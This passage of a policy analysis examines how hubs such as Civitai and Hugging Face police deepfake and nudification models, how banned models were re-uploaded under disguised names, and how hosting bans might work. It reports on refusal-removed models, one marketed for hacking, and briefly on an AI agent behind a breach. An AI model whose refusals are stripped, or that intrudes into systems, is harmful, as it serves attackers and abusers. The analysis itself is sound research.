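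Small companies face smaller maximum fines. For breaches of the nudification ban, the limit is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore owe at most €140,000, which would still hurt.

### Large companies and the small-developer argument

In July 2026, the EU extended this limit on fines, along with simpler technical documents, to small mid-caps, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). These companies can have up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The trade group ACT listed the extension among its requests in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). A €150,000 compliance bill would be 0.1% of turnover for a company at the top of that range, a much lighter burden than for a physiotherapist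 who makes image models in the evening.

Larger companies use the argument too. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, which also published the July 2026 industry letter against premature restrictions on open models. The 2023 position paper praised other draft EU laws for exempting open-source collaboration whether or not corporate developers took part. This is sensible, because a shared piece of code is no more dangerous when a Microsoft employee contributes it. But an exemption designed that way protects an activity, and volunteers' lack of money does not justify extending it to Microsoft. If the aim is to protect people who can't afford compliance, the exemption should not cover companies that can.

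The argument also depends on how much a host must do, and some existing duties are light. EU copyright law exempts open-source software platforms from any expectation that they filter uploads in advance. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts the smallest platforms from some of its procedures, and Australia's duties on hubs consist largely of setting and enforcing terms of use. A small host that only has to publish its rules, answer complaints and remove abusive tools will have costs closer to the $6,000 in the example above than to the $150,000.

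## Movement to less accountable venues

People who can't get a model from a policed hub can look for it elsewhere. Objectors argue that these users move to venues with looser rules or nobody to receive a complaint, so policing reduces total harm only slightly or even increases it.

Even when some users move to less accountable venues, policing still reduces harm if most give up or end up somewhere no worse. The displacement argument depends on how many people carry on and how much damage they do after moving.

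### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

Suppose a rule pushes a share *r* of an abusive activity off a hub. A share *d* of that activity resumes elsewhere, where each unit is *k* times as harmful as before. The harm that remains, as a fraction of its old level, is:

(1 − *r*) + *r* × *d* × *k*

Suppose policing removes 90% of the harmful activity from a hub (*r* = 0.9), 40% of the removed activity resumes elsewhere (*d* = 0.4), and that activity does 1.5 times as much harm there as it did on the hub (*k* = 1.5). The 10% that stays on the hub still does 10% of the original harm, and the 36% that resumes elsewhere does 54%, so total harm falls to 64% of its original level.

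Subtracting the old level, 1, from the formula leaves a change of *r* × (*d* × *k* − 1), so enforcement backfires only when *d* × *k* is greater than 1. If 40% of the displaced activity resumes, enforcement backfires only if the new venue is more than 2.5 times as harmful as the old one.

| Share pushed out (*r*) | Share that resumes (*d*) | Relative harm there (*k*) | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
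| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | 154% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 88% |

In the last row, harm stays high mainly because the hub barely enforces its rule, as happens in practice. Civitai lets users post "bounties", paid requests for a model or an image, and in August 2024 it banned bounties for depictions of real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that such requests were still on the site when they wrote. A critic who saw little improvement after a rule like that might blame displacement, even though hardly any users had needed to move to another site.

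The formula leaves out the lawful activity that a rule pushes out along with the abuse. It also describes a single moment, although a new venue may grow for years. *k* can be below 1 because some people move to venues where they can do less damage.

### What Civitai hosted before its ban

Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people is the best-documented case of displacement from one model hub to another. Hawkins and colleagues had measured the supply of such models a few months before the ban.

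Almost all of the nearly 35,000 models the researchers identified came from one search of Civitai, for models their creators had tagged "Celebrity". It returned 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024. The models came from 2,804 accounts, about half of which had contributed only one model, while a single account had uploaded 975. The tag was not used only for widely known people, since one of those depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

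The paper's best-known finding, that 96% of deepfake models targeted women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for image generators with Stable Diffusion or Flux (another family of open image models) in their names and dropped those with few downloads. They labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 were for depicting identifiable people, and about 2,000 of those people appeared to be women. Civitai hosted roughly nine in ten of the 2,080.

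Hawkins and colleagues generated no images for ethical reasons, so they counted tools and downloads rather than abuse. Creators had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.1% "nsfw", the usual label for explicit material. They had a reason to avoid the "nsfw" tag, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The prohibition did little to stop people from making such images on their own computers. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes watching people download a model of a woman's likeness from Civitai, combine it with a separate model of a sex act, and post the results elsewhere.

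Replacing a deleted model also takes little time or data. Hawkins and colleagues found creators who had used as few as 20 photographs, and a tutorial advertised as producing results in 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. A ban on such models can therefore fail even if nobody saves a copy, as long as enough people are willing to make new ones.

### The ban and the re-uploads

In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It also stopped creators from earning money from real people's likenesses and made that material harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The changes did not satisfy the payment processor, which dropped the site. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May,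 leaving users unable to buy the site's currency or start new memberships.

On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the ban on content depicting real people. The ban covered images as well as models, including fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. The company cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week. But it also wrote that prospective payment partners required the change and that it had to finish within days, so the need to take payments probably explains the timing better than either law.

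Some users had anticipated the ban and set up a Discord server earlier in May to save models before Civitai deleted them. By 27 May it had more than 100 members, but Civitai had already made many models inaccessible. One member said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". In a Telegram channel for making non-consensual pornography, a prolific creator complained that the removals had affected him badly. Maiberg expected the ban to hamper such people significantly, though not for long.

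The archivists had software for copying models to Hugging Face in batches, which helps explain how more than 5,000 were there by July. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model". To find a particular woman's model, a user entered its old name, Civitai address or hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) on a separate website, which linked to the disguised copy. 404 Media traced the copies in the same way, starting from a list of deleted models supplied by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich.

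Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the 5,000 that turned up on Hugging Face were at most about a tenth of them. A tenth is a low estimate of how many survived, though, because the archivists were still working and other users had taken models to Tensor.Art, a rival hub that soon restricted celebrity likenesses under payment pressure of its own.

It is also a poor estimate of *d*, which concerns use rather than files. Downloads on Civitai were very uneven. According to figures in Hawkins and colleagues' study, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the total but had nearly 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, a tenth of the files could have met much more than a tenth of the demand. However, users now had to know about a separate website, which casual visitors to Civitai had never needed to do.

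In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 33,804 models of real people on Civitai in January 2025 and could identify 8,243 of the individuals depicted. Civitai's later ban on such models left private copies in use, so it mainly reduced the number of strangers who might download one for the first time.

The destination, Hugging Face, was larger and better known than Civitai, with a content policy, a reporting system and a valuation in the billions. It doesn't fit the usual picture of users retreating to an obscure site beyond the reach of the law, although it did not answer 404 Media's questions about the models. But the disguised names made the copies harder to police. A woman could search Civitai for her own name and ask the site to remove the model, but the same search on Hugging Face would have found nothing. The disguise probably lowered *d*, by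 keeping casual users away, while raising *k* for the women whose models survived.

### Measurements since the ban

Nobody appears to have published a count of the abusive images people made before and after the ban. Ghosh and colleagues' data end in January 2025, and they leave the ban's effects to future research. Two studies from 2026, however, show what remained available.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for image models that advertised a purpose the hubs prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, dating from October 2022 to May 2026. Their definition combined the rules of seven hubs, so it includes a lot of lawful pornography as well as models that copy commercial characters. Only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. Comparing this figure with the 34,439 in Hawkins and colleagues' study can't show how well the ban worked, because Wang and colleagues used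 keyword searches and counted only models that an AI classifier labelled with high confidence.

The busiest month in Wang and colleagues' data was April 2025. About 62% of the models dated to that month were on an archive site that preserves models from other hubs and publishes no content policy. Most of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first round of new restrictions. The researchers call this a mass migration and suggest that the restrictions influenced where developers chose to publish.

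The evidence points more towards copying than towards creators leaving. Every model that Wang and colleagues found on the archive site was a mirror of one from another hub, and thousands of developers are unlikely to have decided to move their models there on the same day. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May, so creators seem to have stayed where their audience was while somebody else backed up their models.

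Most of the 8,318 models on the archive site were redundant backups, since 88% were not known to have been banned anywhere. The other 997 had disappeared from Civitai. Civitai's decision made them less prominent, but they were still available from the archive.

The archive site depended on Hugging Face for much of its storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts, so a small group of volunteers can evidently keep a large catalogue available. Four-fifths of those repositories had no description or a blank one, which makes them hard for other users to notice and report.

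That concentration also makes the catalogue vulnerable. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of banned models. An identical copy has the same hash even if it is renamed, so Hugging Face could check uploads against Civitai's list without running the models. Anyone who retrains or edits a model changes its hash and escapes the check, but that takes more effort than copying thousands of files in a batch. Hubs would also have to review one another's lists, since a model that broke Civitai's rule on Indiana Jones may be acceptable elsewhere.

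Models can also move from hubs to inference providers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in the catalogues of two companies, nearly all in Runware's. Customers of such a service don't need to find an archive or own a graphics card. The companies don't disclose how often customers use these models. They could refuse to run them, which makes this form of displacement easier to stop than the use of copies on private disks.

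The other study looked at people who make the images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from a 4chan board where users ask one another for fake sexual pictures. In 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, they identified 24,105 such images and videos, as well as links to 1,451 sexual AI models. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host.

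Deletion had failed for these users, but the 63% figure doesn't mean that 63% of deleted models survive. Cui and colleagues counted only working links, and people have little reason to share dead ones, so a model that vanished completely would not appear in their data. Regulars on a board devoted to this abuse are also among the people most likely to know where the archives are.

Some users no longer needed a model of a particular person. Newer tools can undress someone in a single photograph or turn the photograph into a sexual video. Cui and colleagues attributed two-thirds of the videos on the board to one open-weight video model, Wan. About 56% of all the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities. A ban on celebrity likenesses does not protect a student whose classmate has one picture of her. This is displacement to a different method rather than a different site, and a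 hub can limit it only by also addressing general image editors, for instance by requiring the filters that most of Hugging Face's popular Spaces lacked.

### Communities removed from social media

Researchers know more about what happens when a social media company closes a community. In 2015 Reddit shut several forums, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) found that many members stopped using Reddit and that those who stayed reduced their hate speech by at least 80%. This is good evidence that the ban improved Reddit, but it is little evidence about whether the hate speech moved elsewhere, because the study did not follow the people who left.

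Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against their forums. The forums were r/The_Donald, for Trump supporters, and r/Incels, for men who resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. Posts, active users and newcomers fell significantly in both communities, but the users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before. In the displacement model, *d* was below 1 for both communities, and *k* was probably above 1 for r/The_Donald.

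In late 2022, several technology companies stopped providing services to Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. It went offline repeatedly over several weeks but came back. In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2024) found that its traffic, posts and active users fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. If half the posts remained, each would have had to do twice as much harm on average to cancel the benefit. The researchers nonetheless judged the campaign a failure because it had set out to close the forum.

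Parler, a social network popular with the American right, gives the objectors more support. It was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. A second study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, from 2023, compared Parler's users with similar people and found that the shutdown raised users' chance of visiting another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe networks, including Parler, did not fall. Gab and Rumble already offered much the same thing, so Parler's users lost little by switching.

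A replacement can also outgrow the original. In 2018, Reddit banned r/deepfakes, where users traded face-swapped pornography. MrDeepFakes opened the same year and became a prominent marketplace for such videos before it closed in May 2025. The software improved enormously in those seven years, so Reddit's ban doesn't explain all of that growth. Still, a study that measured displacement a few months after the ban would have missed most of it.

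These results apply only partly to model hubs. A forum that loses half its members becomes less useful to the rest, but a model file works equally well no matter how many people use it, and one volunteer can copy a thousand such files overnight. Closing a community should therefore reduce activity more reliably than deleting files that many people have already saved.

The difference between casual and committed users probably carries over. Casual visitors to Civitai relied on its search box, sample pictures and built-in generator, and most of them had no reason to join an archiving group on Discord. They are also numerous, and if they account for much of the harm, deleting a model from a popular hub will help even though the regulars on 4chan still have it. It will help much less where a few committed people do most of the harm. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, one person had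 made 780 images and videos.

Parler's example suggests considering what alternatives users have before acting. When Civitai removed its models of real people, Hugging Face let users upload the same files for free. If the two hubs had acted together to remove them, users would have been left with worse substitutes.

### Whether a ban on hosting Chinese models could work

Objectors make a similar argument about American proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models. When the Trump administration returned to the idea in July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explained why enforcement would be difficult. The models are on public hubs and file-sharing networks. A company can download one and run it offline, where regulators can't see it. If the company then trains the model further on its own data, it is hard to say whether the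 result is still Chinese.

All of this is a good reason to doubt that a government could stop Americans from possessing the models, but it is a weaker objection to a rule against hosting them for others. Regulators can easily find commercial hosts, and the large ones have a lot to lose by defying the law. The draft order on liability would have relied on this.

Such a rule could greatly reduce use, because the best Chinese models need expensive hardware and many companies, including Airbnb, use them through a host. A company that lost its host would have to buy or rent servers and hire people to maintain them, which makes sense mainly for heavy users. Most others would probably switch to a permitted model. However, there are no public figures for how much use of Chinese models goes through American hosts, so "most use" remains a reasonable guess.

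Price, however, gives some companies a reason to look for a host abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text) from its V4-Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5. A customer that generated a billion tokens a month would pay $870 for DeepSeek's model and $50,000 for Anthropic's. Few companies would need the more expensive model for every task, though, and there are cheaper American models.

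The displacement model can show how much this matters. Suppose a ban removes 90% of the use that passes through American hosts, and that the harm in question is the risk of leaked data or sabotaged code. The displaced customers might divide like this:

| Where they go | Share | Risk relative to an American host | Contribution to *d* × *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted models | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The same models on their own machines | 25% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
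| The same models at foreign hosts | 15% | 3 | 0.45 |

These numbers are invented. Running a model in-house is less risky in this example because no outside company sees the data, though the model might still write insecure code. A foreign host is riskier because it receives everything the customer sends and may be hard to sue. With these shares, *d* × *k* is 0.575 and total risk falls to about 62% of its old level. If 30% of customers went abroad and only 45% switched to permitted models, *d* × *k* would be 1.025 and total risk would rise slightly, to 102% of its old level.

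A hosting ban would therefore need to make foreign hosts hard to use. Tom's Hardware notes that an individual can get around a block on DeepSeek's website with a VPN, which disguises the user's location, but that restrictions on payments and app stores still work. A company that tried to run the models through a foreign subsidiary could face cloud providers' identity checks and American export rules. According to the same article, officials hoped to avoid an outright ban by using procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure to get companies to drop the models. Those methods work on companies with reputations and government contracts to protect, which are also the least likely to move to a disreputable host.

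The value of a hosting ban depends on whose behaviour the government wants to change. If the aim is to protect American businesses from hidden flaws in Chinese models, a ban reaches the right people, since most businesses will obey the law and don't want to be sabotaged. It is much less useful for keeping capable hacking tools away from criminals, because lawful customers who pose no such threat will give up the models, while criminals can ignore the ban, keep the weights they have downloaded and rent servers under false names.

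Old copies also stay useful longer for some purposes than for others. A model of a particular woman's face saved in 2025 will still produce convincing pictures of her years later. A downloaded language model, by contrast, falls behind within months as better ones appear, so a company that depends on it will eventually want a new version. American hosting rules can't stop Chinese developers from publishing one, but the Chinese government could, and in July Uren reported that it was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models.

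## How far the objections have shaped Hugging Face's rules

Hugging Face took in thousands of models that Civitai had deleted, and it still allows a great deal that campaigners want removed. Open-source objections may be one reason. An objection has influence when a company changes a rule, keeps it narrow or leaves it unenforced because users, developers or researchers complained. This excludes cases where the company would have done the same anyway because of a law, bad press, the cost of moderation or its own interests.

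The company's own interests are the hardest of these to rule out. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and in July 2026 it relied on one to investigate the intrusion into its systems, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). It would probably write permissive rules even if nobody complained, so a rule that suits the objectors is weak evidence that they influenced it. The evidence would be stronger if the company gave a complaint as its reason for the rule, or if the rule's wording followed somebody's request.

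### "Ethical openness" in 2023

In a 2023 newsletter, staff at Hugging Face described their approach to moderation as "ethical openness". They rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of releasing models. Instead, they proposed to judge each model by where it came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. If users flagged a model as high risk, the company would consider four responses:

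- showing the model less prominently in trending lists and feeds
- asking the owner to gate it
- asking the owner to make it private
- disabling access to it

The two middle steps require the owner's agreement. Owners also get the first chance to deal with a complaint, since they are asked in the newsletter to make "reasonable efforts" to address reports. An even milder option, for violent or sexual material, is a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which shows visitors a warning they can click past.

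The system is about as gentle as people who fear that hubs will delete too much could want. But the newsletter presented it as its authors' own view of good practice and cited no complaint about excessive removal. Several of the authors were AI ethics researchers, and they wrote as much about preventing harm as about keeping models available.

One of the four responses, the gating feature, clearly came from community pressure. Hugging Face rushed it out in June 2022, when users and researchers were demanding limits on GPT-4chan, and their complaints made the site stricter.

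### The content policy

In June 2023, Hugging Face published a new content policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) called consent a "core value" that covered both what users see and how people's identities are represented on the site. The company promised to intervene in disputes between users and repository owners "only when necessary". It thanked users for their "invaluable input" but gave no example of a rule that their comments had changed.

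Under the current policy, some material is "subject to immediate action". ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes bans on content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. The same list bars cryptomining and trading rewards for likes. Hugging Face's interest in protecting its own computers and rankings is enough to explain those last two rules.

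The policy is narrower on images of real people. It forbids sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent", but 404 Media pointed out in July 2025 that it doesn't explicitly forbid a model that recreates someone's likeness. Two of the models that users had moved from Civitai depicted Vladimir Putin. Somebody might want them for satire, which Hugging Face's rule could allow but Civitai's ban on depicting real people would not.

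Objectors to over-removal want that room, but there is little sign that Hugging Face left it for their sake. A wider ban would have required staff to work out who appears in the output of a huge number of files. The company had also disabled the singing Xi Jinping models, so it was not a firm defender of political parody.

In another respect the policy is very broad, the opposite of the clear limits on removal that some objectors want. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face "may also moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges" from advances in machine learning. The policy sets no criteria for using this power and promises no notice. Hugging Face could therefore take down a refusal-removed model later, even if nothing on the current list of banned material applies to it.

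Users have little formal say over changes to Hugging Face's policies. ConductAtlas reports that anyone who keeps using the site for ten days after the company posts a new policy counts as having accepted it. Users can send the company objections, but it has no obligation to consult them before making a change.

The procedures for enforcing the policy are closer to what objectors want, though legislators created the most important protections for uploaders. Hugging Face can "unrank" content to make it less prominent, remove it, or suspend the account. Someone who disagrees with a decision can complain by email, and users in the EU can still go to an outside settlement body under the Digital Services Act. When an uploader contests a copyright notice, the sender has 14 US business days to take legal action, a procedure modelled on American copyright law.

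Hugging Face handles reports about repositories in public, which may reassure people who distrust secret removals. Reports about comments go to the company's moderators, according to the Hugging Face *Moderation* page. In 2023 the company said it encouraged open discussion for the sake of transparency. Public reporting suits a developer who wants to answer an accusation, but is much less suitable for a woman who would have to announce, next to a model of herself, that people are using it to make pornography. She could instead report it by email, which the company also accepts.

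### Australia's rules for model hubs

The clearest case of outside pressure comes from Australia. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces a standard for websites, apps and storage services that took effect on 22 December 2024. The standard has a separate category for hubs, called "model distribution platforms". A service falls into this category if one of its purposes is to make machine-learning models available and it lets users upload them.

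In emails to GitHub in 2025, eSafety explained what the standard requires of such a platform:

| Area | What the hub must do |
|---|---|
| Terms of use | Require account holders to reduce the risk that uploaded models will produce child sexual exploitation material, which includes CSAM, or pro-terror material |
| Known misuse | Take appropriate action once it learns that somebody has used a model to make such material |
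| Complaints | Investigate promptly and tell the person who complained what happened |
| Deterrence | Use systems, and technology where appropriate, to discourage people from storing or sharing such material |

The hub must also have and enforce policies against a wider range of material, including some that involves violent crime or drugs. The list eSafety gave GitHub didn't include testing every model before publication.

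GitHub objected that it was not a model hub. In its reply of 24 May, it said that it blocks ordinary files larger than 100 MiB and that its separate system for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 GiB. Many models are bigger. The company said it had not created the site to store files that large, and that the vast majority of what it hosted had nothing to do with AI. It did sometimes host scripts and documentation for models, often with links to models kept elsewhere.

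On 5 June, eSafety rejected this argument. It said that distributing models need only be one purpose of the service, however small, and that a site can allow uploads even if it is badly suited to them. It added that supporting code and documentation also counted. eSafety had earlier told GitHub that a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, or something very like it, seemed to be available there. Research had found CSAM in that model's training data and indicated that people had used the model to make more of it.

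GitHub's next reply was closer to the open-source case against policing. It said that because it didn't run the models, it could not detect their misuse or enforce many of the policies the standard required. GitHub was right that a hub can't see what happens on users' own computers. But the standard requires a hub to act on misuse only once the hub becomes aware of it, so hubs don't have to monitor those computers.

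Hugging Face had more reason to worry than GitHub because it was clearly a hub. The regulator, eSafety, warned it that Australians were misusing some of its models. eSafety said people had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children and survivors of abuse. After they discussed compliance, Hugging Face changed its terms.

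ConductAtlas quotes the resulting clause, which requires that before uploading anything, users take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The Australian standard uses the same phrase and pairs the same two kinds of material. Hugging Face's clause is slightly broader because it applies to "any content", which includes datasets and Spaces as well as models. The close match with the standard is enough to explain the clause.

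eSafety describes the duty as binding on all account holders, while ConductAtlas in one place labels it a duty on Australian users. The quoted sentence contains no such restriction, so eSafety's reading seems better. It is also unclear when Hugging Face changed the policy, which is dated 10 April 2025, because eSafety announced the change some time after September of that year. Hugging Face may have changed the text months before the announcement, or later without updating the date, but the standard was already in force in either case.

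The change also binds Hugging Face. The company must enforce the new terms if it learns, from a user's report or its own checks, that someone has broken them. If it fails to, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million from the company, which was then valued at over US$4.5 billion.

eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards*, a January 2026 briefing, records two formal warnings under the regulator's industry standards, one to a random video-chat service and the other to a provider of nudification sites. Hugging Face appears only in the list of companies that had changed their practices. It therefore seems to have changed its practices in response to informal warnings, backed by the possibility of a large penalty.

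The briefing also shows that this pressure was limited. The Australian rules on illegal material cover sexual images of children, but eSafety cannot use them to tackle systemic abuse of adults' images. Hugging Face could comply fully and still host models for undressing adult women. A second set of Australian rules deals with pornography and self-harm material, mainly to protect children. A draft of those rules, eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), would not require hubs to carry out a risk assessment. A hub also would not fall into the stricter category for generative AI services just because visitors can run a hosted model on it, as they can in a Space. Hosts would welcome both provisions, but the draft does not include a reason for either, so it's unclear whether anyone's objections played a part.

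GitHub's emails are the most detailed objection on record to the Australian standard, and they came from a large host rather than volunteers. There is little evidence of how Hugging Face's users received the new clause, but they would have had grounds to complain. Several developers told Kang and colleagues that someone who builds on other people's models often can't know how those models were trained, so it is hard to say which steps would be "appropriate".

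The clause may also have attracted little attention because it changed little in practice. Few of the popular Spaces that AI Forensics reviewed in 2026 checked their output. The new duty had evidently led few creators to add a filter, though that isn't the only step they could take.

### The deepfake models that Transformer reported

Press coverage has also influenced Hugging Face, though less. In July 2025, about a week after 404 Media reported on the models re-uploaded from Civitai, Transformer found that they were still on Hugging Face. Dozens were designed explicitly to make pornographic images of famous women. Many had file names or descriptions that referred to pornographic image generators. A handful of accounts seemed to have uploaded much of the collection, and one mentioned the Civitai archive in its profile.

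One model was meant for making sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager in the sample pictures. It had been on the site for almost five months, even though Hugging Face's rules already forbade all sexual content involving minors.

When Transformer asked for comment, Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged Transformer to report any it knew of. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself or why it had done nothing since the earlier article.

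Shortly before publication, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to every model it had reviewed. By 24 July the company had removed some of them but left up several that the article had described, including a video model whose description alluded to a film the actress had made at 15. The prolific uploaders kept their accounts, and Transformer quickly found many more models from them that were clearly intended for deepfake pornography.

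The removals followed press attention, so they don't show whether the objectors had any influence. The models that stayed up are better evidence, because the usual excuse of scale doesn't apply to them. Hugging Face staff had a list of links, so they didn't have to search millions of files, and many of the file names included the model's purpose.

Hugging Face gave no reason for its choices. Some staff may have worried about removing lawful work, but slow or careless review would explain the result at least as well. Few open-source advocates defend sexual models of a teenager. In 2024, the company's executives called non-consensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" in *Teen Vogue*, but also wrote that "responsibility lies with society as a whole". A host that believes responsibility is shared this widely could leave the problem to others without any prompting from its users.

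### August to December 2026

AI Forensics' July 2026 audit brought much stronger pressure, including questions from a US senator and a French referral to the European Commission. Open-source defenders responded with the neutrality argument. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* (2026) summarises their case that blaming Hugging Face for what users do would also implicate GitHub and every cloud company, and that safeguards therefore belong in the models and in the law.

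ConductAtlas recorded no change to Hugging Face's content policy between May 2026, when it first captured the text, and 21 October. It's unclear whether the company revised the policy in the remaining six weeks before the EU's nudification ban took effect. An unchanged text doesn't show that the defenders persuaded anyone, because the policy already prohibited sexual content made without consent and the critics' main complaint was that the company did not enforce it.

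The biggest change came on 3 September, when Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that users would not need Nvidia's chips. Huang also said Nvidia could help improve the platform's safety and its evaluation of models. The announcement mentioned no new content rules, moderators or filters, so it is hard to tell what that help will involve.

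Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the site open. It had already released more than 500 models there, and it sells the chips that many people use to run open models. If Hugging Face's rules stay permissive under its new owner, commercial interest will be as good an explanation as loyalty to the community.

Enforcement did change in one case. In early October, Hugging Face took down a refusal-removed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the same creator still had another refusal-removed version of the model on the site in November. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. According to the creator's tests, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

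At first sight, Hugging Face seems to have distinguished between the two models by their purpose. Its policy bans content designed to break into computers, and the deleted model's name indicated that it was for attacks. The remaining model simply lacked most of its refusals, which a defender might want as much as an attacker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool called Heretic for making such models, told Stokel-Walker that the process just "turns a model into an answering machine".

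But the company didn't apply that line consistently. Other models that their creators advertised for offensive hacking stayed up, including one that they said had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others. The stakes were fairly high, because Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in another set of tests once its safeguards were removed.

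### Civitai and two companies that provide model access

Civitai's users objected to its 2025 ban on depictions of real people, but it went ahead because it needed to take payments. This suggests that user complaints have little influence when someone else controls a hub's access to money. Hugging Face then tolerated many of the same files. It is probably less exposed to such financial pressure, since its investors included Google and Amazon and it had many business users. The difference between the two hubs may therefore reflect their finances more than the strength of their users' complaints.

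Companies that offer access to running models can be much stricter or much looser than either hub. GitHub told eSafety that its model service offered a small, curated selection with content filters that customers cannot switch off. Abliteration.ai, by contrast, sells access to models with their refusals removed, including versions of GLM-5.3, through a browser or a software interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company says that defenders need such models to imitate attackers, while critics warn of misuse. The objection to refusals has shaped this service directly because the people who object are its customers, a bargaining power that most people who download free models from Hugging Face lack.

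### Which rules the objections might explain

The evidence for each of Hugging Face's main rules and decisions points to a different cause:

| Rule or decision | Does it suit the objectors? | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Milder steps before deletion | Yes | The views of the company's own staff |
| Gating | Partly | Users who wanted GPT-4chan restricted |
| Outside appeals in the EU | Yes | European law |
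| Power to moderate unlisted content | No | The company's wish to keep its options open |
| Duty to reduce CSAM and pro-terror risks | No | Australian law |
| Removal of some deepfake models in 2025 | Mostly neutral | Press attention |
| No general ban on models of real people | Yes | Unclear |
| No general ban on refusal-removed models | Yes | Unclear |

The last row is the best support for the claim that the objectors influenced Hugging Face's rules. Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to the American public radio station WYSU (2026). A wider count that included models tagged as uncensored passed 6,500 in July.

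Hugging Face allows these models even though a blanket ban would cost less than sorting the attack tools from the rest, so cost doesn't explain its policy. Creators tag the models openly, so staff could find and delete most of them with a simple search, although some creators would then drop the tag. Reviewing 6,500 models at half an hour each would take 3,250 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

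Hugging Face may have held back because it agrees with the developers, wants their traffic or expects them to protest. If it expects protest, the objectors have influenced it, but there would be almost no evidence of this, since nobody needs to complain about a rule that the company never proposed. Records of internal discussions, or of a draft ban that Hugging Face dropped after hearing from users, could settle the question. Without either, the objectors can fairly say that the company's rules on refusal-removed models match their wishes, but not that their objections are the reason for those rules.

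## Whether the objections weaken support for AI safety measures

The objections to policing hubs concern what a host should do about other people's files, but they could also weaken support for safety measures that have nothing to do with hubs if people come to see every safety rule as a threat to open models. Between 2023 and 2026, the objections more clearly changed the content of safety measures than reduced support for them.

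The objections could weaken two coalitions. One is made up of AI developers that make safety commitments together, such as hiring outside auditors. These commitments cost money and can delay a product, so each company has a reason to hold back if a rival does. The other is a political alliance for safety laws, which includes legislators, campaign groups, researchers and some of the same companies.

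A developer of open models could refuse a commitment by arguing that it can't control weights after release, and its closed rivals could use that as an excuse to refuse too. A clause about hosts could drive away researchers and civil-liberties groups that would have supported the rest of a bill. Companies that dislike the whole bill could also campaign against it by pointing to its effect on volunteers, who attract more sympathy than large companies.

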